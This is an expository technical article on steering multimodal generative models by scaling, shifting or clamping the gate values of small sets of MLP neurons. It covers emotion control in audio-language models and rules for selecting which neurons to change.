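# Controlling what multimodal generative models express by scaling, shifting and clamping small sets of neurons

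## Neurons, small neuron sets and the attributes a model expresses

A multimodal generative model is a neural network that handles more than one kind of data, such as text, speech and images, and produces at least one of them. People usually control its output by giving it instructions or training it further. They can also change some of the numbers inside the network while it runs, without changing its trained weights. The most local way to do this is to change only a small set of neurons, which are individual numbers inside one type of block in the network.

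Zhao, Ulgen and colleagues (2026), in *Neuron-Level Emotion Control in Speech-Generative Large Audio-Language Models*, amplified emotion-related neurons in Qwen2.5-Omni-7B, a language model that takes in speech as well as text and can also speak. They first looked for neurons whose activity was associated with successful sad speech more than with other emotions, and kept 0.5% of all the neurons they monitored. They then gave the model a recording of a sentence in a neutral voice, instructed it to say the same sentence sadly, and doubled the values of the selected neurons while it generated its answer. They didn't change the recording, the instruction or the weights. They did the same for happy, angry and surprised speech. Twenty listeners compared pairs of clips and judged which better matched the requested emotion. On average, they chose the clip with amplified neurons in 62% of comparisons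 and the ordinary one in 27%.

### Tokens, layers and the residual stream

Most current multimodal generative models contain a transformer, a network that processes its input as a sequence of tokens. A token is a small piece of data, such as part of a word, a short stretch of sound or a patch of an image. The model turns each token into a vector (a list of numbers) and passes it through a stack of layers, 28 of them in the language-model part of Qwen2.5-Omni-7B. The model uses the last layer's vector to compute which token should come next, adds that token to the sequence and starts again. An intervention that alters one token can therefore alter everything after it.

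Each layer has two main components. Attention moves information between token positions, and the feed-forward block, or MLP, transforms the vector at each position separately. Neither component replaces the vector. Each computes an update and adds it to what is already there, as Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, explain in their survey of research on the internal workings of neural networks. Leaving aside a normalisation step, the rule for layer ℓ is

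r_ℓ = r_{ℓ−1} + a_ℓ + h_ℓ

where r is the hidden state that passes between layers, a is the update from attention and h the update from the MLP. Researchers call this running sum the residual stream. After any layer it equals the vector for the original token plus every update so far, so whatever an intervention adds to one MLP's output goes into the sum that all later layers take as their input.

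### The gated MLP

In the original transformer, the MLP multiplies its input by a matrix, applies a nonlinear function to each coordinate of the result, and multiplies by a second matrix. Shazeer (2020), in *GLU Variants Improve Transformer*, replaced the first multiplication with two parallel ones. One branch goes through the nonlinear function and gives the gate values g. The other gives a second vector v of the same length. The block multiplies the two coordinate by coordinate and projects the result back to the width of the residual stream:

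h = W_o(g ∗ v)

With equal parameters and computation, the gated variant SwiGLU predicted held-out text slightly better than the older design (a log-perplexity of 1.636 against 1.677, where lower is better). Shazeer had no explanation for the gain and credited it to "divine benevolence". *Is SwiGLU's Open Positive Tail Necessary?* (2026) notes that major model families, including PaLM, LLaMA and Qwen, adopted the design.

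A neuron is one coordinate of the intermediate vector g ∗ v. The matrix W_o has one column for each neuron, so the formula also reads as a sum over the N neurons of the block:

h = g₁v₁w₁ + g₂v₂w₂ + … + g_N v_N w_N

Here w_n is the nth column of W_o. Training fixes that column, and the input determines only the number that multiplies it. For example, a neuron whose column is (1, 0, −2), with a gate value of 3 and a second-branch value of 0.5, adds (1.5, 0, −3) to the residual stream. Doubling the gate value makes it add (3, 0, −6), which has the same direction and twice the length. If the second-branch value is −0.5 instead, the neuron subtracts (1.5, 0, −3), and doubling the gate value makes it subtract twice as much.

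The sign of a neuron's activation usually comes from v, because the nonlinear function in SwiGLU returns large positive inputs almost unchanged and turns large negative ones into almost zero, with a shallow dip below zero in between. Gerstner and Schütze (2025), in *Understanding Gated Neurons in Transformers from Their Input-Output Functionality*, stress that a gated neuron can therefore add its output vector in one context and subtract it in another. They compared the input and output weights of neurons in 12 text models, including Qwen2.5-7B. Neurons that add more of a direction they respond to prevailed in the early and middle layers, while later layers tended to have neurons that remove it.

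Studies of emotion neurons measure and change only the gate value g. Zhao and colleagues do this, as do two related papers from the same year, *Discovering and Causally Validating Emotion-Sensitive Neurons in Large Audio-Language Models* (Zhao, Schuller and Sisman, 2026) and *Multilingual Emotion Neurons in Large Audio-Language Models* (2026). A positive gate value shows that a neuron can contribute, but not whether it adds or subtracts its column, or whether that column makes the output sadder. A neuron that is active during sad speech might even reduce the sadness, and only an intervention can determine which effect it has.

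### Attribute and content

An expressed attribute is a property of the output that a listener, reader or viewer can judge, such as the emotion in a voice, the presence of an object in a caption or the style of an image. Content is what should stay the same when the attribute changes. The two are fairly easy to separate in speech, since the same words can sound sad or cheerful, and an image can keep its objects and layout while its style changes. They are harder to separate in captions, because an object that the caption mentions is itself part of the message. The content to preserve is then the rest of the description, along with its fluency and its agreement with the picture.

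Without this separation, a broken output can pass for a successful one. Suppose a model is meant to say "the meeting starts at nine" sadly, but instead says in a mournful voice that it is sorry about the meeting. A judge of emotion would accept the clip, even though the original message is missing. Zhao and colleagues list refusals, uncontrolled paraphrase and invented content as typical failures of language models that convert speech. Older voice-conversion systems tended to fail by distorting the sound, which makes words harder to hear but doesn't change their meaning.

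Even with no changes to its neurons, a model can be better than another at expressing an emotion and worse at preserving the words. In the same tests, an automatic judge classified 52.20% of the sad conversions by the unmodified Qwen2.5-Omni-7B as sad, but the model's word error rate (wrong, missing and added words as a share of the reference text) was 19.00% across the four emotions. MiniCPM-o 4.5, another audio-language model, had a word error rate of only 2.95%, but the judge classified just 2.33% of its sad conversions as sad.

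Recognising emotion is related to expressing it, and evidence about recognition is easier to collect. In a recognition test, the model hears a recording and picks the speaker's emotion from a list. In their recognition study, Zhao and colleagues looked for emotion-sensitive neurons, which they define as neurons that activate preferentially on inputs tied to a particular emotion. Answers in a recognition test are a few tokens long and have almost no content to damage, so changing a set of neurons can appear harmless there and still garble a spoken sentence.

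### Neurons and sparse autoencoder features

Some papers instead use "neuron" to mean a feature of a sparse autoencoder, a separate network trained on the activations of an existing model. The encoder converts an activation vector of d numbers into a vector several times longer, and the decoder reconstructs the original from it. Training penalises both the reconstruction error and the total size of the entries in the long vector, which pushes most entries to zero for any given input. Each entry is one feature, and its column in the decoder is a direction in the original model's activation space.

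A feature resembles a neuron in that each multiplies a fixed vector by a number that depends on the input. But a neuron is part of the model's own computation, while a feature belongs to the auxiliary network. To steer with a feature, researchers run the encoder, change the feature's value, and feed the resulting change back into the model. If they feed back the whole reconstruction instead, its errors alter the model's behaviour even when the researchers have changed no feature.

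Barez and colleagues report that many features found in this way correspond to one concept much more closely than single neurons do. A "small" set of features also differs from a "small" set of neurons, because one feature's decoder column can have non-zero values in every coordinate of the activation vector. Intervening on a single feature may therefore change the model more than intervening on hundreds of neurons.

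### Superposition and side effects

The nonlinear function in the MLP acts on each coordinate separately, which distinguishes those coordinates from any other basis for the same vector. Nothing comparable distinguishes the coordinates of the residual stream. Barez and colleagues therefore describe the MLP coordinates as a privileged basis, and a single neuron in such a basis can represent one concept.

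A single neuron often responds to several different concepts. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a theoretical treatment of deep learning, gives the example of a neuron that responds to city names, date formats, programming-language tokens and proper names, depending on context. Researchers call such neurons polysemantic. The best-known explanation is superposition, in which a network stores more concepts than a vector has dimensions. *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) demonstrated this in small networks with synthetic data, for instance with five features that had to fit into two dimensions. Two dimensions have room for only two perpendicular directions, so any further feature must overlap with the others. The overlap does little harm if the features rarely occur together, and the networks did store more features than they had dimensions when the features were rare. In such a network,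 each concept is spread over several neurons and each neuron helps represent several concepts.

Superposition is still a hypothesis for large language models. Barez and colleagues point out that polysemantic neurons can arise even when there are enough neurons to give each concept its own. The cause of polysemanticity makes little difference for control. If a neuron contributes to both sadness and date formats, its column carries some of each, and doubling the gate value doubles both contributions.

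In theory, changing many neurons together offers some protection against unwanted effects. Suppose each of k selected neurons pushes the hidden state by s in the wanted direction and by u in some unrelated direction of its own. The wanted pushes add up to ks. If the unrelated directions are random and independent, the pushes along them partly cancel, and their sum has a length of only about u√k. With 1,000 neurons, the total wanted push is 1,000 times that of a single neuron, while the total unrelated push is about 32 times that of a single neuron.

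The weak point is the assumption that attributes are independent. Sad speech tends to be slow and probably goes with particular words. Neurons chosen because they are active in sad speech may also be linked to those words, in which case the side effect grows as fast as the intended effect.

### The sentiment unit and the translation neurons

The idea of controlling output through single units predates today's multimodal models. In *Learning to Generate Reviews and Discovering Sentiment*, Radford, Jozefowicz and Sutskever (2017) trained a recurrent network to predict the next byte in more than 82 million Amazon product reviews. A recurrent network reads text step by step and carries a memory forward, and this one's memory had 4,096 units. Training used no sentiment labels, yet a threshold on one unit sorted film reviews into positive and negative with 92.30% accuracy, compared with 92.88%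 for a classifier that used all 4,096 units.

Radford and colleagues then held that unit at +1 or −1 at every step while the network wrote new reviews, and the tone of the reviews changed to match. The evidence for this part is thin because it consists of a page of samples, with no success rate and no measure of what else changed. Control was also incomplete, as one review from the negative setting opens with "Great little item" before it turns to complaint. They suspected that this was due to the training data, which had over five times as many five-star reviews as one-star reviews.

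In *Identifying and Controlling Important Neurons in Neural Machine Translation* (2018, published at ICLR 2019), Bau, Belinkov and colleagues measured how often they could change a grammatical property of a translation by changing a few neurons. They used recurrent networks that translate from English, and ranked the neurons in the encoder, which reads the source sentence, by how well each one predicted the property. For the word they wanted to affect, they replaced the values of the top neurons with a number derived from the average activity under the two forms of the property. Changing one neuron turned past tense into present in 67% of cases and present into past in 49%. Changing five neurons changed number (singular or plural) in at most 37% of cases and grammatical gender in 21%, and changing more neurons did not help. Bau and colleagues conjectured that the network spreads number and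 grammatical gender over more neurons than it does tense.

At the best setting for tense, translation quality fell by about 2 points on BLEU, a standard measure of overlap with reference translations. Stronger changes could ruin the translation. The network normally translated "The interested parties" into Spanish as "Las partes interesadas". A small change to a number neuron produced the correct singular, "La parte interesada". A larger change produced "Gran útil", roughly "great useful", which is still singular but doesn't translate the source.

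## What scaling, shifting and clamping do to a neuron's output

Zhao and colleagues doubled the gate values of their sadness neurons. In their translation experiments, Bau and colleagues instead overwrote neurons' values with a number they chose. Both are ways to strengthen a neuron's activation, but they have different effects. For example, doubling leaves a value of zero unchanged, while overwriting replaces it. In a gated MLP, the effect also depends on the second-branch value v, which multiplies the gate value g and can be negative.

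### Five operations on the gate value

Zhao and colleagues define scaling, additive shift, floor clamping and deactivation. They apply each to the gate values of the selected neurons, after the nonlinear function and before the multiplication by v, and leave all other neurons alone. If g is the old gate value and g′ the new one, the definitions are:

- Scaling: g′ = (1 + α)g
- Additive shift: g′ = g + b
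- Floor clamping: g′ = max(g, m)
- Deactivation: g′ = 0

The paper uses α for the constant in each of the first three. Separate letters make it clearer that the constants measure different things, since α is a proportion, while b and m are amounts of gate value.

A fifth operation, fixed clamping, sets g′ = c regardless of g. Radford and colleagues did the equivalent when they held their sentiment unit at +1 or −1. Deactivation is the same as fixed clamping with c = 0 or scaling with α = −1.

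The MLP's output is the sum of g_n v_n w_n over all its neurons, so changing the gate values in a set S changes the output by

Δh = Σ (g′_n − g_n) v_n w_n, summed over the neurons n in S.

Modifying a single neuron changes the layer's output by the change in the neuron's gate value g, times its second-branch value v, times its column of the output matrix. This formula is exact because the output matrix acts linearly and v doesn't depend on g. In the first modified layer, g and v are the values the model would have computed without the modification. Later layers and later tokens compute different values of g and v because they start from an altered residual stream, and the formula applies to those new values.

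### One neuron at three tokens

Suppose a neuron's gate and second-branch values are 0.8 and 1.5 at one token, −0.2 and 1.5 at the next, and 0.1 and −2 at a third. Without intervention, the neuron adds 1.2, −0.3 and −0.2 times its column at these tokens. The table gives the change each operation makes to these multiples.

| Operation | Change in general | g = 0.8, v = 1.5 | g = −0.2, v = 1.5 | g = 0.1, v = −2 |
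|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scaling, α = 1 | αgv | +1.2 | −0.3 | −0.2 |
| Additive shift, b = 0.5 | bv | +0.75 | +0.75 | −1.0 |
| Floor clamping, m = 0.5 | max(0, m − g)v | 0 | +1.05 | −0.8 |
| Fixed clamping, c = 0.5 | (c − g)v | −0.45 | +1.05 | −0.8 |
| Deactivation | −gv | −1.2 | +0.3 | +0.2 |

Scaling preserves the neuron's original pattern across the tokens. The neuron now adds 2.4, −0.6 and −0.4 times its column, so its contribution at the first token is still four times as large as at the second, with the opposite sign. Scaling has no effect where the gate value is zero, so it can strengthen a neuron only where it is already active.

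With an additive shift, the change no longer depends on the gate value. In the example, the change is largest at the third token, even though the gate was almost shut there, because v is largest at that token. An upward shift produces a change with the same sign as v, so the same shift adds the neuron's column at two tokens and subtracts it at the third.

Floor clamping changes only the two tokens with lower gate values, because the first token's gate value is already above the floor. Fixed clamping has the same effect on those two tokens but also lowers the first token's gate value to 0.5. This reduces the neuron's total contribution from 0.7 to 0.5 times its column, even though the clamp was meant to amplify the neuron. To raise the gate at every token, c has to be higher than any value the neuron reaches without clamping.

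The second token has a negative gate value, which is possible because the usual nonlinear function in these blocks, SiLU, dips slightly below zero. SiLU turns an input z into z/(1 + e^(−z)), which has a minimum of about −0.28. Scaling makes negative gate values more negative, and doubling pushes any value below about −0.14 past that minimum. For example, −0.2 becomes −0.4, which SiLU can't produce. Gerstner and Schütze point out that a weakly negative gate reverses the sign of the neuron's contribution, and they found neurons for which this matters. Floor clamping removes these negative values even when the floor is zero, so a setting of zero changes the model under floor clamping but not under scaling or shifting.

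The same constant can have a stronger effect in one operation than in another, so Zhao and colleagues chose different constants for different operations to keep the strengths roughly comparable. One way to match strengths is by the average size of the change. In the example, doubling changes the three contributions by 1.7 in total, ignoring signs, and a shift of b changes them by 5b, so the matching shift would be 0.34. This match holds only for this neuron, because a shift of 0.34 is small for a neuron whose gate often reaches 5 and large for one whose gate rarely exceeds 0.1. Scaling adjusts to each neuron automatically, whereas a shift, a floor or a fixed value does so only if researchers choose a separate constant for each neuron.

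### What a silent neuron adds when its gate opens

Shifts and floors force open gates that the model had left shut. What the neuron then adds depends on v, which the model computes from the MLP's input x as a weighted sum, v_n = p_n · x, where p_n is a fixed vector of weights. Substituting this into the formula for the shift gives

Δh = b Σ (p_n · x) w_n.

An additive shift adds an ungated term that is linear in the input. This is equivalent to adding a copy of each selected neuron with the same second branch and the same column, but with its gate fixed at b.

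The effect of such a copy depends on the relative directions of p_n and w_n, which Gerstner and Schütze compared by measuring the cosine between them. If the cosine is close to 1 (nearly the same direction), the copy increases the part of the input that lies along p_n, whether that part is positive or negative. If it is close to −1 (nearly opposite directions), the copy reduces that part. Neither effect depends on the gate's usual behaviour, even though researchers selected the neuron for that behaviour.

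Training also does little to constrain v at these tokens. During training, each token's correction to p_n is proportional to g at that token, so it is close to zero when the gate is shut. The values of v at silent tokens are therefore mostly by-products of what the model learned at other tokens. This is a deduction from the formulas, not a measured result, but it is a reason to expect more side effects from shifts and floors than from scaling.

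In some neurons, however, v isn't arbitrary. Gerstner and Schütze found many neurons in which the gate weights and the second-branch weights are nearly perpendicular but seem to represent the same concept, which they call double checking. When the gate of such a neuron is forced open, v still carries some evidence about the concept, so a shift may have a sensible effect.

### Changing the gate, the product or the weights

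Researchers can also intervene one step later, on the product gv. Scaling gv has the same effect as scaling g, since (1 + α)g × v = (1 + α) × gv. *FearCaut-Qwen* (Zhou, 2026) scales the product in a model that takes in images and text, so for a given set of neurons it uses the same operation as Zhao and colleagues. The two approaches can still select different neurons, because ranking them by g can give a different order than ranking them by gv.

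Scaling is also equivalent to changing weights. Doubling gv gives the same result as doubling either w_n or p_n. Doubling the weights of the gate branch does not, because the nonlinear function comes after them. In the example, doubling the input that gives a gate value of 0.8 produces about 1.92 instead of 1.6.

Liu, Tam and colleagues (2022) used this equivalence in *Few-Shot Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning is Better and Cheaper than In-Context Learning* to adapt language models to new tasks. They froze the model and trained only multipliers that rescale the neurons in each MLP and two kinds of vector inside attention. The multipliers start at 1, so the model is unchanged at first. After training, users can fold them into the weight matrices, so the adapted model needs no extra computation. In tests on a three-billion-parameter model with a few dozen examples per task, this was the only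 method compared that was more accurate than retraining the whole model.

Rescaling activations can therefore change a model's behaviour a great deal. Liu and colleagues trained a separate multiplier for every neuron, while emotion control applies one untrained constant to a small set of neurons, but the same algebra applies to both. A model with doubled gate values in 0.5% of its neurons computes the same function as an ordinary model in which 0.5% of the output columns are multiplied by two, provided the intervention applies at every token. The practical difference is that researchers can switch off an intervention on activations, or apply it to only some requests.

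Shifting the product is a different operation from shifting the gate. If researchers add b to gv in every selected neuron, the output changes by

Δh = b Σ w_n.

Neither g nor v appears in this expression, so the change is the same vector at every token and for every input. This vector is a dense steering direction made by summing a few columns. In Qwen2.5-VL-7B, the model that Zhou used, each layer has 18,944 neurons and a residual stream of 3,584 numbers. Selecting 0.5% of a layer's neurons would mean summing about 95 columns, and the result would probably have non-zero values in nearly all 3,584 positions, so an intervention on a small set of neurons can still be dense in the residual stream.

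Li, Patel and colleagues (2023) describe the same equivalence for attention in *Inference-Time Intervention*. To make a text model, LLaMA-7B, answer more truthfully, they shifted the activations of selected attention heads, the parallel units that make up the attention component. The shift comes just before a linear projection, so it adds a single constant vector per layer, however many heads they select. They point out that this vector can be written into the model's bias terms, which are constants the model already adds. The same reasoning applies to the MLP, where a linear projection also comes next. Unlike Zhao and colleagues, who use a uniform shift, they shift each head by a multiple of the standard deviation of its activity along the chosen direction, which accounts for how much that head normally varies.

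A uniform shift of the product can also have opposite effects in two models that behave identically. Gerstner and Schütze note that reversing the signs of both p_n and w_n leaves a neuron's behaviour unchanged, because the two minus signs cancel. Take a neuron with g = 1, v = 2 and the column (1, 0), which adds (2, 0) to the residual stream. With the signs reversed, v = −2 and the column is (−1, 0), so the neuron still adds (2, 0). Shifting the gate by 0.5 adds a further (1, 0) in both versions, but shifting the product by 0.5 adds (0.5, 0) in the first version and subtracts it in the second. To avoid this, researchers would have to choose a sign for each neuron, for instance from the usual sign of gv when the attribute is present. Scaling and shifting the gate don't have this problem.

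The effect of clamping also depends on which value is clamped. Clamping the gate at 0.5 makes the neuron in the example add 0.75, 0.75 and −1.0 times its column, so its output still varies with v. Clamping the product at 0.5 makes it add 0.5 times its column at every token, regardless of the input.

### Expected effects on the attribute

These formulas describe the change in one MLP's output, but what matters for control is a change in the attribute. Let y be a score for the attribute, such as a judge's confidence that a clip sounds sad, and let d be the direction in the residual stream along which y rises fastest at a given token and layer. For small interventions, the change in y is approximately the sum of

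(g′_n − g_n) e_n, where e_n = v_n (w_n · d),

over all selected neurons and all tokens. The number e_n is the neuron's effect on the score per unit of gate value. Scaling changes the score by α times the sum of g_n e_n, deactivation changes it by minus the same sum, and shifting changes it by b times the sum of e_n alone.

Scaling up the selected neurons should therefore strengthen the attribute if they have positive effects at the tokens where their gates are open. Shifting requires more, because it gives tokens where the neurons are silent the same weight as tokens where they are active. Zhao and colleagues predict in general terms that scaling, shifting and floor clamping will strengthen the emotion for which they selected the neurons. They use deactivation to test whether the model depends on those neurons.

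Deactivation should lower the attribute. In the approximation, it has exactly the opposite effect to doubling, so each can be used to check the other. If both make speech sadder, the neurons probably don't promote sadness in any simple way, and the intervention may be disturbing the model in general.

An intervention on one attribute should leave the others roughly unchanged. Zhao and colleagues test this by asking the model for one emotion while amplifying the neurons selected for another. Their judges give each clip a single label, so even an intervention that works as intended can lower the share of clips labeled with the requested emotion. For example, amplifying happiness neurons may make clips that should be sad sound slightly happier, so that fewer are labeled "sad". A rise in the share labeled "sad" would be harder to reconcile with specific control.

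Changing the same number of randomly chosen neurons should barely change the attribute, because the positive and negative effects would mostly cancel. Li and colleagues ran a similar check with directions in attention heads. Their main measure combines truthfulness with informativeness, so a model can't score high by declining to answer. The unmodified model scored 30.5%, compared with 31.2% after a shift along random directions and 42.3% after a shift of the same nominal strength along the truthful directions.

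A random set of neurons is a fair comparison for scaling only if its neurons are about as active as the selected ones. Scaling changes the output in proportion to gv, so doubling the activations of mostly inactive neurons hardly alters the output, whatever those neurons represent.

### Neurons with the wrong sign

All these predictions assume that neurons active when an attribute is present also promote it. Gate values alone can't show whether they do. In the three-token example, counting positive gate values would mark the neuron as active at the third token, where it contributes −0.2, and inactive at the second, where it contributes −0.3.

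Depletion neurons, as Gerstner and Schütze call them, are the clearest case of neurons that weaken what they respond to. The gate and the second branch of such a neuron both respond to a certain direction, but its column points in the opposite direction. If the direction stands for sadness, the gate opens during sad speech and the neuron removes some of the sadness. A selector would rank the neuron highly, but doubling its output would make the speech less sad, and deactivating the neuron would make the speech sadder. If 30% of the neurons in a set are depletion neurons and all are equally strong, the net effect is 40% of what it would be if every neuron had the right sign.

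The output of other neurons changes sign with the context. In what Gerstner and Schütze call proportional change neurons, the gate and the column share a direction, while the second branch responds to something unrelated, such as whether the next word is likely to be a verb. Amplifying such a neuron could increase sadness before verbs and reduce it elsewhere.

The rule used to select neurons can make an intervention push in the wrong direction. One rule that Zhao and colleagues tested ranks neurons by how far their activity for one emotion deviates from their average over all emotions, in either direction. A neuron that is active at 40% of tokens on average gets the same score for sadness whether it is active at 70% or 10% of tokens in sad speech. In the second case, its activity is a sign that the speech is not sad, so amplifying it would probably be counterproductive.

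Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Rewriting or Reweighting?*, use a signed measure of how much each neuron contributes to its layer's total update. They take the dot product of the neuron's contribution and the update, then divide by the squared length of the update. Suppose a layer's update is (2, 0), made up of one neuron's contribution of (3, 0) and another's of (−1, 0). Their scores are 1.5 and −0.5, which add up to 1. Even if the second neuron is always active, it works against the update, and doubling its contribution would make the update smaller.

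Wang and colleagues applied this measure and a measure of plain activation to repetition and sycophancy (agreeing with whatever the user believes) in 23 text models. The contribution measure produced patterns that were more alike across model families than those based on activation. But it doesn't show whether a neuron strengthens or weakens an attribute, because it measures the neuron's contribution to the layer's update. For example, a neuron that opposes its layer's update may still make the speech sadder.

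### Later layers and unusual values

Even if every sign is right, the rest of the network responds to the change. For example, a depletion neuron in a later layer might remove part of the added sadness. After deactivation, other neurons with similar columns may compensate, so an unchanged attribute doesn't prove that the deactivated neurons didn't contribute to it. Zhou reduced the values of neurons associated with fear in steps and found that the model's recognition of fear declined mainly when the values were close to zero. This would be expected if the remaining activity were enough for most of the task, but having to choose one answer from a list could produce a similar threshold.

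Interventions in several layers can also reinforce each other. Suppose the selected neurons in each of ten layers respond to the sadness already in the residual stream and add 10% to it. Over the ten layers, the sadness grows by a factor of 1.1¹⁰, or about 2.6. If researchers double the neurons' outputs, each layer adds 20% and the factor is 6.2. If they triple them, it is 13.8. The effect grows faster than the scaling factor. Adding a constant vector at each layer doesn't compound this way by itself, because each layer adds the same amount regardless of how much sadness is already there.

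Real networks limit such growth, since each layer normalises the residual stream before using it. But when one component becomes very large, normalisation shrinks everything else. In layers 22 to 24 of Qwen2.5-VL-7B, Zhou measured an average hidden-state length of between about 244 and 391, while the average difference between fearful and neutral scenes had a length of 33 to 59. If an intervention adds a perpendicular vector of length 50 to a state of length 300, normalisation shrinks the original content by 1.4%, compared with 29% if the added vector has a length of 300. Zhou decided against steering on that larger scale, reasoning that it would push the hidden state far outside the range seen in training and ruin the model's output.

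The attention experiments by Li and colleagues provide some evidence that unusual values don't always break a model. As they increased the strength, the combined score for truthful and informative answers first rose and then fell, partly because the model replied "I have no comment" more often. Their best setting was still far outside the usual range, with a shift of 15 standard deviations in 48 heads. It raised the share of true answers from 31.6% to 49.1%, while cross-entropy, a measure of error in predicting ordinary text, rose only from 2.16 to 2.48.

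The damage also depended on how Li and colleagues spread the intervention. They compared shifting whole heads with shifting the same number of single coordinates, which they picked from all heads by the size of their weights in a truthfulness classifier. Shifting the scattered coordinates produced more true answers (55.3% against 45.1%) but a lower combined score (39.2% against 42.3%) and higher cross-entropy (4.01 against 2.41).

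## How the neurons are selected

Researchers use correlation to select the neurons they will scale, shift or clamp, and do not test at this stage whether those neurons influence the output. They run the unmodified model on labelled examples, record which neurons are active for which emotion, rank the neurons with a rule called a selector, and keep the top fraction, often 0.5%. Qwen2.5-VL-7B has 530,432 neurons in its language-model layers, so 0.5% would be about 2,650.

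### Keeping only the successes

In their speech study, Zhao and colleagues took 200 neutral sentences from each of six English speakers and had the model convert every recording into happy, angry, sad and surprised speech. They recorded gate values throughout but used only those from successful conversions, where a separate emotion classifier assigned the requested label and the word error rate met a 15% threshold. Without this filter, a refusal or a flat reading would count as angry speech because the instruction had asked for anger. The word error rate is based on the text that the model writes alongside its speech, so it misses words that are garbled only in the audio.

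The number of successes depends heavily on the judge. In tests of the unmodified Qwen2.5-Omni-7B, a classifier that relies mainly on sound accepted 0.13% of the angry conversions, while a larger audio-language model accepted 10.93%. At those rates, the 1,200 recordings used for selection would yield about two angry successes under the first judge and about 130 under the second, before the check on words.

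The filter is simpler in the recognition study, where Zhao and colleagues kept the recordings whose emotion the model had named correctly. Some of those answers must have been lucky guesses. On MSP-Podcast, one of the study's three collections of emotional speech, Qwen2.5-Omni-7B chose among five emotions and was right 44.9% of the time. If it guessed at random whenever it didn't recognise the emotion, about three in ten of its correct answers would be guesses.

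Both studies also limit the number of successes per emotion, to 50 in the main speech experiments and to between 200 and 1,000 in the recognition experiments. Without this limit, an emotion with few examples would appear to have more distinctive neurons than it has, because an average over fewer examples is noisier and so more likely to look extreme.

Filtering for successful conversions can make the words differ between emotions, even though the speech recordings contain the same sentences in every emotion. The model may convert some sentences successfully into happy speech but not into angry speech, so a selector could pick neurons that respond to particular words. Every successful sad conversion also follows an instruction that asks for sadness, so some of the selected neurons may respond to the instruction rather than to how the model carries it out.

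Zhou checked for a related problem in his vision-language experiments, in which the model chose one of four emotion labels for a photograph. He trained a simple classifier to read the emotion from the model's hidden state. At the first token of the answer, the classifier was already 66.1% accurate at layer 0, where the model had done almost no processing, because that token contained the answer. At the last token of the prompt, accuracy at layer 0 was 25%, which is chance, so Zhou took his measurements there.

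### Firing rates

For each neuron n and emotion e, the studies by Zhao and colleagues reduce all the recorded values to one number, the firing rate:

P_n(e) = K_n(e) / T(e)

T(e) is the total number of tokens in the successful examples of emotion e, and K_n(e) is the number of those tokens at which neuron n's gate value is positive. If the sad examples contain 10,000 tokens and a neuron's gate value is positive at 4,000 of them, its firing rate for sadness is 0.40.

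The firing rate ignores the size of the gate value. A neuron that stays just above zero in neutral speech and reaches 5 in sad speech has the same firing rate in both, although doubling its value would have a much larger effect in sad speech. Long recordings also count for more than short ones, because the formula pools tokens instead of averaging over recordings.

### Four selectors

The emotion studies compare four ways of ranking neurons by their firing rates, along with a random choice as a control:

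- Firing probability (LAP): P_n(e) itself.
- Entropy (LAPE): H_n = −Σ q_n(e) log q_n(e), summed over the emotions, where q_n(e) is P_n(e) divided by the sum of the neuron's firing rates for all emotions. Lower is better.
- Absolute deviation from the mean (MAD): |P_n(e) − P̄_n|, where P̄_n is the neuron's average firing rate over all emotions.
- Margin over the runner-up (CAS in the speech study, ConAct in the recognition study): the neuron's highest firing rate minus its second highest. The neuron gets this score only for the emotion with the highest rate.

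The rules can disagree completely. The table gives invented firing rates for three neurons and their scores as candidates for the happiness set.

| Neuron | Happy | Angry | Sad | Surprise | Firing probability | Entropy | Deviation | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.90 | 0.89 | 0.91 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 1.39 | 0.00 | none |
| B | 0.40 | 0.10 | 0.12 | 0.10 | 0.40 | 1.17 | 0.22 | 0.28 |
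| C | 0.05 | 0.45 | 0.44 | 0.46 | 0.05 | 1.21 | 0.30 | none |

Ranking by firing probability puts neuron A first because it is always active, even though it has nothing to do with happiness. It would also rank first for anger, sadness and surprise. Sets chosen this way are likely to share most of their neurons, so comparing the "happy" set with the "sad" set would mostly compare the same neurons.

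The deviation rule ranks C first because C fires far less often in happy speech than in other speech, and the rule ignores the direction of the difference. Amplifying C may therefore make speech less happy, and deactivating it might have little effect on happy speech, where its gate is already mostly shut. Without the absolute value, C would score −0.30 and B would rank first with 0.22.

Under the margin rule, B is the only candidate for happiness. A has its highest rate for sadness and C for surprise, each by a margin of just 0.01. The rule never puts a neuron into two sets, and it never ranks a neuron higher for being silent. But it misses neurons shared by two emotions. A neuron with rates of 0.40 for happy, 0.39 for surprise and 0.10 for the other two separates lively speech from the rest quite well, but its margin is only 0.01.

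Entropy measures how evenly a neuron's firing is spread over the emotions, and its maximum for four emotions is 1.39. Selecting neurons by low entropy alone would favour those that hardly ever fire. For example, if a neuron's gate opens at two tokens in 10,000 and both are in happy speech, its entropy is zero, the best possible score. In the speech study, Zhao and colleagues therefore first drop every neuron whose firing rate is below a threshold for all emotions. They then keep the neurons with the lowest entropy, up to five times as many as they need, and select those that fire most often for the target emotion.

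The entropy rule's choice depends heavily on the threshold. A threshold of 0.5 would remove B and C from the example and leave only A, the neuron that is always active. At 0.3, all three would pass. If the low-entropy group had room for two, it would contain B and C, and the rule would select B because it fires more often for happiness. The entropy rule can therefore select the same neuron as either the margin rule or plain firing probability.

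### Where the margin rule comes from

The margin rule comes from work on images. In *Finding Culture-Sensitive Neurons in Vision-Language Models*, Zhao, Choenni and colleagues (2025) looked for neurons that fire preferentially on questions about pictures from one of 25 cultural groups. They used English translations of all the questions to avoid finding neurons that respond to a language instead of a culture. Their entropy threshold was strict, at the 95th percentile of all firing rates.

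They introduced the margin because they distrusted deviation from the mean as a way to select neurons. In Qwen2.5-VL-7B, the standard deviation of the firing rate across cultures was larger than the mean for 12.27% of neurons, and they argued that a large deviation in such a neuron might reflect general variability and not a preference for one culture. In LLaVA-v1.6-Mistral-7B, this was true of only 0.03% of neurons, so they expected the two rules to pick similar neurons there.

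The argument is weaker than it looks, because highly selective neurons also have a standard deviation above their mean. For example, a neuron that fires at 10% of tokens for one culture and never for the other 24 has a mean of 0.004 and a standard deviation of about 0.02, yet the two rules score it almost identically, at 0.096 and 0.10. The rules differ mainly on neurons that fire for several cultures at once and on neurons like C that are unusually silent for one. That difference seems a better reason to prefer the margin.

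In the same study, firing rates differed little between cultures. The average neuron's rate had a standard deviation of 0.015 to 0.020 across cultures, depending on the model, and no neuron's standard deviation exceeded 0.20. If firing rates vary about as much across emotions, B and C would be among the most variable neurons in the network.

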